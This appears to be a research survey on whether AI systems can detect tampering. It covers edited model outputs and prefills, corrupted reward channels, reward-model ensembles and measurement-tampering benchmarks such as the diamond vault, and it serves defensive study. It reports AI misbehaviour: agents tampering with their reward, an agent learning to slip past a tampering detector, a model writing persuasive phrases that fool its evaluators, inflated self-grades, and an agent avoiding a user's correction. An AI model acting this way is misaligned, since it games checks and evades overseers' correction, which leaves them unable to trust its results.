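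It is also unclear whether a model should act on such a weak signal. Suppose it flags 80% of false premises and 20% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If one question in 20 has a false premise, a flag raises the probability of a false premise from 5% to only 17%, so the model would usually be right to answer anyway. In the experiment, half the premises were false, so the same flag would raise the probability to 80%, but the models had no way to determine that proportion.

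A probe can't show whether the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues did this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), using pictures of familiar things in the wrong colours, such as a blue banana. These pictures conflict with what the model learned in training rather than with a second channel. Ten models favoured the colour in the picture in 58% to 96% of cases. When a model favoured "yellow" instead, its hidden states usually distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as well as when it favoured "blue".

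Next, the researchers replaced the model's hidden states for the blue banana with those for a yellow one, at a single layer. Replacing the whole sequence of states changed 60% to 84% of the answers from blue to yellow. Replacing only the last state changed 1% at most, even though the researchers could already read the answer "blue" from it. Nguyen and colleagues' probes also read the last state. Their models and questions were different, but the banana experiment shows that information can be easy to read from a state that has almost no effect on the answer.

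### When someone edits the model's own words

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next step. Its own earlier text is therefore another channel that someone who controls the software can tamper with.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. He tested 19 open models, each with 100 simple questions and 101 replacements. He measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text it produced next. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens (words or pieces of words) after each edit was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an untampered answer. The largest rise means the model gave those tokens, on average, about 42% less probability than usual.

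Three of the tested models then judged all the answers, including their own. Between 62% and 97% of answers, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The share that remarked on the word ranged from 1% to 46%. Fewer than one answer in a thousand stated that a word had been swapped with another.

The models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. One apologised for writing "rowboat", saying "My mistake!" Another suggested that "doormat" was a typo in the user's question.

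The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that a model detects tampering. Any odd word makes the next ones harder to predict, and a phone's autocomplete would show the same rise. The two models with the largest rises remarked on the odd word in only 13% and 3% of their answers. The models had little chance to explain what had happened, because nobody asked them and the software kept replacing "the" in whatever they wrote about the problem. Typing errors cause odd words much more often than intruders do, so blaming a typing error is a sensible guess.

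Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when one of their own messages has been replaced. Safety researchers often write part of a model's side of a conversation, called a prefill, to see how the model would continue. In each of 198 conversations, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's messages with text from another source, then asked models to rate how likely it was that the message was foreign. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Several older models scored below chance, the lowest at 0.34.

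When the same models only had to continue the conversation, all 14 mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. In one case, the researchers had swapped an answer about coping with a Holocaust denier for a passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked about the passage, but when asked only to continue, it returned to the original subject and never mentioned the passage.

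A model can also resist tampering without reporting it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference on a trivial matter, such as its preference for small independent games over blockbusters. When the inserted text looked like the model's private reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted view in 49% of cases. In about half of those, it said afterwards that the text was its own. When the researchers instead inserted the start of an answer, it correctly disowned the text but still followed it in 28% of cases.

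Some of the successes depended on accidental clues, as with the silent openings that revealed deepfakes. A quirk in the testing software had left hidden tags in messages from another company's model. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 34% of the messages in one set of chats when the tags were present, but only 10% when they were removed. An attacker who avoided such traces would be harder to catch. However, newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and they may notice more.

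### How far the comparison with people goes

Like people, these models generally rely more on the clearer source and seldom mention a conflict unless asked about it. People also miss false premises. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. The film study had no comparison group of ordinary viewers, so it doesn't show that models are worse than people at catching a wrong shirt colour.

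The comparison fails on what it means to keep the conflicting information. The experiments on mandatory fusion tested what people themselves could do with each cue. A probe shows only what an outside program can extract after training on labelled examples. (The decoding of brain scans has the same weakness, which is why the behavioural experiments matter so much.)

Claude Opus 4.6 could identify many of the foreign messages when asked, so it had usable information that it didn't report unprompted. The open models in the film study, by contrast, were barely better than guessing when asked to judge a premise and explain why. There is no evidence yet that those models can use the information the probes find.

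There is also little sign that models decide whether two sources belong together, as people do when they see a light and hear a sound. Barua and colleagues' predictions hardly improved when they let the influence of one source depend on the strength of the other. But every pair in their experiment conflicted, so the experiment could not show whether a model treats conflicting sources differently from matching ones.

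The delivery company's model may confidently answer that the parcel arrived even when the photograph and the customer's message conflict. If the company asked the model about each source separately, as RobustRAG does with web pages, ordinary software could compare the answers and find a disagreement that the model would not have mentioned.

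## Can a learner discover that its reward signal is corrupt?

A company can compare a photograph with a customer's message, but a system that learns by trial and error often has nothing to compare its reward with. Suppose the delivery robot starts getting full reward whenever it stands in a certain car park. It may have found a good place to deliver parcels, or something there may be interfering with its reward software. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out when a learner can tell the difference.

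### True reward and observed reward

Their model divides the world into states, such as the rooms of a house. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which measures how well the learner is doing what its designers want. The learner never sees this number. It sees an observed reward,

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C_s is the corruption function for that state. In most states C_s changes nothing. But in one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. There, C_s turns every true reward into 1.

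"Corrupt" is broader here than "tampered with". It covers software bugs, break-ins and badly chosen rewards, such as one in a boat-racing game that led a program to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a learner collects than one that knew the true rewards from the start.

### Two worlds that look the same

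If any corruption function is possible, the learner is stuck. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption functions change so as to hide the reversal. Here is such a pair for a robot that can either stand in the shower or bake cakes:

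| Activity | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first world, the shower reading is false and the cake reading is accurate, while in the mirror world the reverse is true. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it always bakes, its regret is zero in the first world and 0.6 per step in the mirror world. If it always showers, these figures are reversed. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 0.3 per step in each. Whatever it does, its regrets in the two worlds average 0.3, so at least one must be 0.3 or more, half the largest possible regret. More experience would not help, because the robot's observations would be the same in both worlds.

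The mirror world seems absurd to us because we know what showers and cakes are for. The robot can rule it out only if its designers give it similar knowledge, as an assumption about what corruption can look like.

### Why exploring more doesn't help

Even assuming that corruption is rare, with at most q corrupt states, is not enough for an ordinary reinforcement learner to discover it, because the learner can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. A robot's readings in the kitchen provide no evidence about the reward in the shower, and a hundred visits to the shower would produce a hundred identical readings, which provide no more evidence than the first.

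Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can fail even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, so changing the learner's motives does not by itself solve the problem. Even if just two of 100 suspect states are corrupt, such a learner can miss 99% of the available reward in the worst case. It has to settle on whichever state looks best, and that state may be one of the corrupt two.

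A "quantilising" learner limits the damage from corrupt rewards without detecting them. It picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of always taking the best. If high true rewards are common and at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the paper shows that a suitable threshold keeps the learner's long-run average regret to at most about 0.06 per step. In a small grid with four good squares and one corrupt one, an ordinary learner observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. The best quantilising learner observed the same 0.92 and earned a true reward of 0.77, although its results varied a lot from run to run.

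### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

To cross-check its rewards, a learner needs what the paper calls decoupled feedback. In state s, the learner receives a reading R̂_s(s′) of the reward in a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. The reading is blank if the learner cannot observe the reward of s′ from s. For example, the household robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. With decoupled feedback, a corrupt state is one where the readings the learner receives may be false, whichever state they are about.

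The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the learner knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair below gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order.

| Feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

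With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the learner can rule out only true rewards of (1, 0), which would make both readings false. With decoupled feedback, any true rewards other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt.

The example works because the two states agree. If state 1 gave (0, 1) and state 2 gave (0, 0), the learner would know that one of them was corrupt but not which. The general theorem therefore asks for more. A learner can discover every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either

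- from at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states, when at most q states are corrupt.

The learner can believe a reading from a safe state. If it has none, it takes a majority vote among readings from different states. The proof is the same as for the more-than-2q rule for sensors, with states in place of sensors. The accurate readings all agree and outnumber the false ones.

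The learner also has to visit all these states, and the proof assumes it moves at random until it has. For 100 states, four possible actions and an average of up to ten steps between any two states, the paper's upper limit on the expected time is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. The theorem shows that the learner can succeed in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

Some kinds of training come closer to meeting these conditions than others. If people carefully evaluate the robot's behaviour back in the laboratory, the laboratory can serve as the safe state. A robot that learns values from stories can hear those stories in many places. A robot that learns by watching a person act gets information mainly about nearby states, so it may have too few viewpoints.

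A learner that discovers the corruption may still behave badly. A robot built to maximise observed reward would go back to the shower even after learning that the reading there was false. The paper's guarantee of good behaviour applies to a learner that uses the readings to estimate the true reward and then maximises that estimate.

### Corruption that the learner causes

In the theorem, q is a fixed number. This fits a single faulty shower, but not a learner whose actions can spread the fault. Suppose the short circuit permanently damages the robot's sensor, so that it gives false readings in every room. Each room then corresponds to two states, one with an intact sensor and one with a damaged sensor. A house with 50 rooms has 100 states, and 50 of them are corrupt. The vote would need more than 100 viewpoints, but there are only 100. Because the damage is permanent, the robot also can't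 return to the intact states, whereas the theorem assumes that it can reach any state from any other.

Engineers could solve this by replacing the sensor in a workshop, provided the robot can't deceive them. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the learner's own actions influence the corruption. They also assume the learner always knows which state it is in, which is doubtful for a robot with a spoofed positioning receiver.

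This is the most important gap for reward tampering, because a learner can gain by corrupting more sources. Suppose the robot's reward depends on a majority of five human raters. Deceiving three of them would earn it the full reward, while deceiving only two would earn it nothing. A robot that learns by trial and error might seldom discover this, but one that can plan could set out to deceive three.

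### Changing the reward function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues analysed these incentives with causal influence diagrams in their later paper, which is also the source of the toy example with fake diamonds. Arrows in such a diagram run from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to change something only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. This holds however capable the system is, but the presence of a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

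The diagrams separate two kinds of reward tampering. Fake diamonds falsify the inputs to the reward function, the program that turns observations into a reward. An agent can also change the function itself. In another version of the example, the function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it to reward diamonds. Two squares on the grid let the agent change the function without the user. An ordinary learner gets the most reward by making the function reward both rocks and diamonds and then collecting everything.

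Comparing sensors can expose only false inputs. If the delivery robot rewrote its reward program to give a reward for every trip, the photograph and the customer's report would both still show correctly that no parcel had arrived. To detect the change, the operator would have to recalculate the reward from that evidence and compare it with what the robot received.

The paper favours breaking the chains of arrows. One way is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by loosening the function later. But an agent that takes its own future behaviour into account may protect the present function even from legitimate corrections. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will always apply has no such motive, so it lets the user correct it, then collects diamonds.

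To guard against false inputs, designers could base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image. An agent that has stuck a fake diamond on its lens can still remember that the diamond is fake. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult if they are encoded as numbers inside a neural network.

The analysis also points to a drawback of the usual advice to add channels. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs the view to plan. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one without losing its own view.

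### Making tampering unprofitable

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) changes the training method so that the agent gains nothing by tampering, even if nobody notices it. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and training makes the scored action more or less likely depending on the score.

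Suppose the robot is equally likely to deliver a parcel or to tamper. The supervisor would score delivery as 1 and tampering as 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the robot receives.

| Which action does the supervisor score? | Average score for delivering | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The one the robot carries out | 1 | 10 |
| One chosen independently | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the robot tampers half the time regardless of which action the supervisor is scoring, so both averages rise by 5 and delivering stays ahead by 1. The general proof has the same form. If k is the scored action and π(k given s) is its probability in state s, each training step changes the agent's settings in proportion to

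(supervisor's score + corruption) × ∇ log π(k given s)

where ∇ is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The corruption depends on the other action, so it is independent of k, and its average effect is the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇ log π. That second average is always zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and making one action more likely makes others less so.

The researchers tested this in the simulated three-dimensional world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), where the agent's task is to collect apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can pick up and move like any other object. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value they stored and the value the agent later read ever differed by more than 10. The table gives the results for a task that involves unlocking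 a door to reach a large apple.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Supervisor's score for the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. A second version, based on a different learning algorithm, tampered in 12% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from using the supervisor's scores, even without decoupling. These scores account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximised only its next score and had no incentive to cross the room to reach the blocks. Without decoupling,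 it still grabbed them when it happened to pass, and decoupling removed the incentive to do so.

A system trained against a discrepancy check can learn to evade it. Uesato and colleagues found that their detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

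Decoupled approval has limits too. The proof requires tampering to shift every score equally, which the researchers consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. If a robot sent customers messages that praised its messaging, it would raise the score for messaging in particular, and the corruption would no longer cancel out. The supervisor also has to judge actions that nobody carried out. In the experiments, a network trained on the true reward made these judgments, and people would probably make them less well.

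Removing the incentive does not make a system's reports accurate either. Africa and Ting also had language models grade their own summaries when the grades did not affect the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grades still exceeded the models' accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. On simple arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, the grades were close to the models' accuracy or below it.

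### Several reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program trained on human judgments to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They can train several reward models and look for disagreement. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 for each task and model size by running the initial training on general text (pretraining) five times, then training each resulting model on preferences five times. On data similar to their training data, the models were almost equally accurate. For example, the smallest models for judging summaries correctly predicted about 66% of human choices, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points across models.

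Two reward models with different pretraining diverged on unfamiliar answers. They disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. Their rankings grew further apart as a language model was trained to score well on one of them, because the language model's answers became less like the reward models' training data.

One way to use this disagreement is to subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average. Suppose an off-topic answer exploits a quirk in one of five reward models and scores 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the final reward is −1. A decent answer that gets 1 from every model keeps its reward of 1. But if a long-winded answer gets 5 from every model, there is no disagreement to subtract, so it gets the highest reward of the three, 5.

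In the experiments, groups of reward models worked better than single ones, and groups whose models had different pretraining worked best, but some faults survived in every group. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. The models in each group shared some mistakes because they had all learned from the same human judgments.

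Developers have since looked for ways to build such groups with less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one in which the reward models share most of their network and differ only in the final layer. However, this sharing probably makes their errors more alike.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if n reward models are independent samples from one training process, the result of training on their average approaches a limit, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This limit is the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero. But if the models share a bias, the limit includes that bias, and adding more models only brings training closer to it.

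Training can also amplify an error that all the reward models share. In their analysis, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales, where r is the reward and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If every reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, the error multiplies that answer's probability relative to other answers by about 7 when λ is 1, and by about 3,000 when λ is 0.25.

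*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a case in which a group of evaluators failed because they shared a weakness. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward depended on the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but much later in training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that worked on most of them.

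A few known answers helped much more. When the researchers showed the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these cases keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting, much as a safe state does in the 2017 theorem. The reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's probability, which may also help. A persuasive phrase that raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04 to the reward, but a wrong answer that the evaluator can check might get a probability of 0.001, which lowers the reward by about 6.9. Even if the evaluator can check only one problem in a hundred, that loss outweighs the gains on the other 99.

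## Can disagreeing measurements reveal that an AI has faked a result?

Known answers to a few problems were enough to keep Rentschler and Roberts's training stable. For many jobs, nobody has even a few known answers, because people can't follow the AI's work well enough to judge it. They have to rely on measurements of the outcome instead, and an AI trained to make the measurements look good may learn to do that without achieving the outcome. This is called measurement tampering, which means interfering with several measurements so that they indicate an outcome that did not occur.

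The usual example is a diamond in a vault, introduced in 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. Suppose an AI runs the vault's security and its owners watch through two cameras. The AI can get a good score by keeping thieves out, or by letting a thief take the diamond and playing an old recording on the cameras' screens. If it fakes only one camera, one screen shows a diamond and the other shows an empty stand. If it fakes both, the pictures match, just as the readings do in the power-grid attack that shifts every relevant meter consistently. Comparing the pictures then reveals nothing, so any evidence of tampering has to come from somewhere else.

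Information about tampering may be found inside an AI model. Suppose the owners train a model to predict what the cameras will show after each action the security system might take. If an action would replace the camera feed with a recording of the diamond, the model may have to infer that a recording is playing in order to predict the picture. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether researchers could extract that information without being told which results were fake.

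### Four datasets

Each example in the researchers' datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that is not used to train the detectors. Some examples are trusted because they are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. The rest are untrusted. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks real positives above fake ones.

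| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How fake positives arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and a printed description of the contents | Decoys and rewritten functions |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
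| Text properties | A passage meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Other edits produce similar features |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Whether it passes each test | The tests miss the error |

The vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an object in the list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and then the program prints the three measurements. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

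Only the vault and the stories contain anything like deliberate interference. In one example from the function dataset, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 without anyone altering them. The stories have a different weakness, because they end before the AI carries out its plan. GPT-4, the language model that wrote them, had to predict what would happen, and its predictions supplied both the measurements and the "truth".

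### Training a probe on disagreements

The method that uses disagreement directly has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements from the text, using trusted and untrusted examples.
2. Freeze the model and record its hidden state at the point where it predicts whether all the measurements will be positive.
3. Train a linear probe on these hidden states to separate the trusted examples from the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree. Leave out all other untrusted examples.
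4. Apply the probe to untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive. Those that look most like the disagreeing examples are probably fake.

For the vault, the probe was trained on 5,000 trusted examples and the 3,000 untrusted ones with mixed measurements. Its training data included none of the 2,000 fake positives or 8,000 untrusted real positives. The probe can work only if a complete fake leaves traces in the hidden state that resemble those of a partial fake.

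On the vault data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, which is high, but it would still raise many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake positives followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real positives. With four real positives for every fake one, as in the training data, about 42% of the flagged results would be fake.

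The probe also did better than the other methods on the stories and the text properties, though it fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, it did worse than the simplest baselines, which no method clearly beat. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the vault data, writing in one place that no method came close to the probe trained on true answers and in another that several almost matched it.

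### How much did the disagreements contribute?

A control method called dirtiness probing suggests that disagreement between measurements may not have added much on the vault data. The method ignores disagreement. It trains a probe to separate trusted from untrusted examples, using only those whose measurements are all positive, on the theory that fakes will look even less like trusted examples than real successes do. The method scored 0.91, only 0.02 below the probe trained on disagreements.

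Both probes may have learned to recognise harder actions, which could explain this result. Trusted programs contain only actions from a list of 29 easy templates, while untrusted ones can also use 76 harder ones. A probe could therefore do well in training by recognising the harder actions, even if it had learned nothing about tampering. It might then do well on the test too, if fake positives contain more of those actions. On the stories, the disagreement probe had a clearer lead, which is better evidence that the disagreements themselves helped.

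It is also unclear how much the vault results depend on the model understanding the code. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the detectors scored similarly. They concluded that the models were mostly finding patterns that had little to do with Python as learned in pretraining. A probe that picks up such patterns may be useful, but it doesn't show that the model represents where the diamond is.

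The test set was also easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers removed cases in which someone had tampered with a measurement but the diamond stayed in the vault. These cases made up half of the generated data. The researchers argue that a system could reasonably penalise tampering in these cases anyway, but an operator who wants to know whether the diamond is there would find some of them hard to classify.

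The probe failed on a variant of the stories in which each story included a note stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would notice signs of tampering. The probe apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would notice, which is useless for catching tampering that the auditor would miss. Training a whole model to detect the evidence, instead of a probe on top of the measurement predictor, raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some versions. The note is unrealistic, but a capable model might make a similar prediction when it plans how to pass an audit.

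### Do failed attempts leave evidence?

Roger and colleagues give one reason to hope that measurement tampering is easier to detect than other things a model might know and its overseers might not: tampering sometimes fails. If two cameras are watching a diamond and a thief disables only one, their pictures contradict each other, whereas if a guard honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty stand. Partial failures like the thief's therefore provide examples of tampering that nobody had to label.

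The method learns from mixed results, in which only some of the measurements are faked, and a more skilled AI produces fewer of these for each complete fake. Suppose that faking a result takes three separate forgeries, each with the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 50%, there will be six mixed results, on average, for every complete fake. At 90% there will be about 0.37, and at 99% about 0.03. If a single action can fake all three measurements, such as taking over the computer that stores them, there may be no mixed results at all.

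Training makes tampering harder to detect this way, because an AI rewarded for consistent measurements will produce fewer that disagree. Researchers have suggested creating examples by having people stage partial tampering, or by training a copy of the AI to tamper where it can do little harm. But staged examples might differ from what the AI would do on its own.

The argument also assumes that disagreement usually comes from tampering. That is roughly true in the vault and the stories, but false in the function dataset, where a program that fails on empty lists will pass some tests and fail others because its author made a mistake. A probe trained on such cases learns to recognise bugs. Text edits can also produce mixed measurements by chance. The researchers suspect this partly explains why their methods did poorly on these two datasets, although they say real defects in the methods could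 also be responsible.

Tampering by someone other than the AI complicates detection further. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them, there has been an attempt at tampering, but the cameras still show a truthful picture. A detector that looks for attempts could penalise the AI for defending the cameras.

### Do faked measurements agree for a different reason?

The other reason for hope is that a model might use different internal steps to predict real and faked agreement, even when the fake is perfect. Recordings from two untampered cameras agree because light from the same diamond reaches both, while recordings from two hacked cameras agree because someone made them match.

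The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who knows exactly how the model works on trusted examples but knows nothing else. The analyst traces how the model predicted the first measurement and tries to deduce the others. If the success is real, the analyst recognises the step where the model infers that the diamond is present, and so expects the other measurements to be positive too. If it is fake, the steps are unfamiliar, and the analyst has no reason to expect the others to match.

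Exclusion fine-tuning was an attempt to exploit this difference. The model still learns to predict each individual measurement from every example, but it learns to predict "all positive" only from trusted examples and from untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement. The hope is that the "all positive" prediction will then depend on the model's internal signal for the diamond and no longer on its signals for individual tricks.

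These experiments provide very little evidence for the argument, though it may be right. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the vault data, but a version that trained only the "all positive" prediction, without the other half of the method, scored 0.90. The researchers concluded that their explanation probably doesn't account for the vault result. Exclusion fine-tuning also performed poorly on the stories and did not help on the other two datasets.

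The researchers acknowledge a more basic limitation of both arguments. They used fixed datasets written by people and GPT-4, and no AI was trying to get a fake past the detector. The AUROC of 0.93 was therefore measured on tampering that nobody had adapted to the probe. An AI trained against a detector could learn to avoid it, as Uesato and colleagues' agent did by moving its blocks a little at a time.

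### Normal results for abnormal reasons

The idea that a faked result has a different cause from a real one belongs to a wider research programme, mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano set out for ARC in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for unusual reasons for an output, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ("ELK" is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The reasons for an output can be normal even when the input is unusual, or unusual even when the input is ordinary.

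The first step of the plan is to collect examples in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The second is to explain, in terms of the model's internal calculations, why it predicts a diamond in those examples. The third is to check, when the model predicts a diamond in a new case, whether the same explanation applies.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video. Every pixel stays the same, but no longer for the normal reason, which is that the same arrangement of atoms stayed in place from one frame to the next. Comparing the pictures could not reveal the swap, however many cameras there were.

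ARC also gives a smaller example that researchers could build. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and a small pattern called a glider travels across it diagonally. Two sensors each read one cell. If the second comes on 200 steps after the first, normally one glider has passed both, but two separate gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings. The task is to determine which happened by examining the internal calculations of a model that predicts the sensor readings. The brain similarly has to judge whether signals come from one source or two, but here the readings are identical in both cases.

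If the method worked, it could also detect a model that answered truthfully during training because it expected to benefit later, then lied once people relied on it. The truthful and false answers would have different internal causes, even if the lies looked plausible.

The largest gap concerns what counts as an explanation. ARC had no adequate definition in 2022, and expected explanations for a large neural network to be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to find. In practice, researchers' probes test whether the hidden states look statistically unusual, which is a much weaker test.

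### The number 561

A faked result could have a different cause from a real one, even if no practical method can detect the difference. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility through an old test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if raising a smaller number a to the power n and dividing by n leaves a remainder of a. For example, when a is 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. But 9 fails because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9.

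Every prime passes this test for every choice of a, and most other numbers soon fail. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes every time. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when n − 1 is a multiple of p − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it by coincidence, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers.

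Carmichael numbers are rare, so someone who tested numbers at random might never find one. But if a program searched for a multiple of 3 above 3 that passes the test, every number it found would be a false positive. Similarly, sensors that are reliable in ordinary use can become unreliable when a planner searches through many actions for one that makes them all positive, if real success is hard and tampering is easy.

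Better tests for primes exist, and they correctly identify 561 as composite. But the old test doesn't show how to construct them, and people used it for a long time before finding an efficient test without such exceptions. Similarly, training might produce a model that predicts sensor readings well but no way to tell why it predicts a good reading. In a sense, the model itself would not contain that information, so neither asking it to be honest nor studying its internal workings would help.

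ARC knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms cannot be told apart efficiently, but did not consider this strong evidence that none exists. It estimated about a 20% chance of a general result strong enough to rule out undetectable sensor tampering. That estimate is a guess about mathematics, and a method that fails in the worst case could still catch most tampering in practice. ARC also discusses several alternatives in case mechanisms can't be distinguished in general. One is to build so many well-protected sensors that deceiving them all is harder than doing the task. ARC finds this unappealing, partly because safety would depend on the defenders staying physically stronger than AI systems that would otherwise tamper.

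### Experiments with Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how well simple detectors recognise when a model gives an answer for an abnormal reason. They trained two small models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use an unreliable shortcut when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The shortcut often gives the right answer, so the output alone may not reveal which method the model used.

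The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with other names of both kinds. A typical detector calculated how far the model's hidden state was from the average normal one, allowing for how much normal states vary. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the detectors.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
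| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures are excusable because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, which left little for a detector to find. The science questions also had nearly all their true answers in the easy set and nearly all their false ones in the hard set. But Llama had learned the shortcuts for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still performed at or barely above chance.

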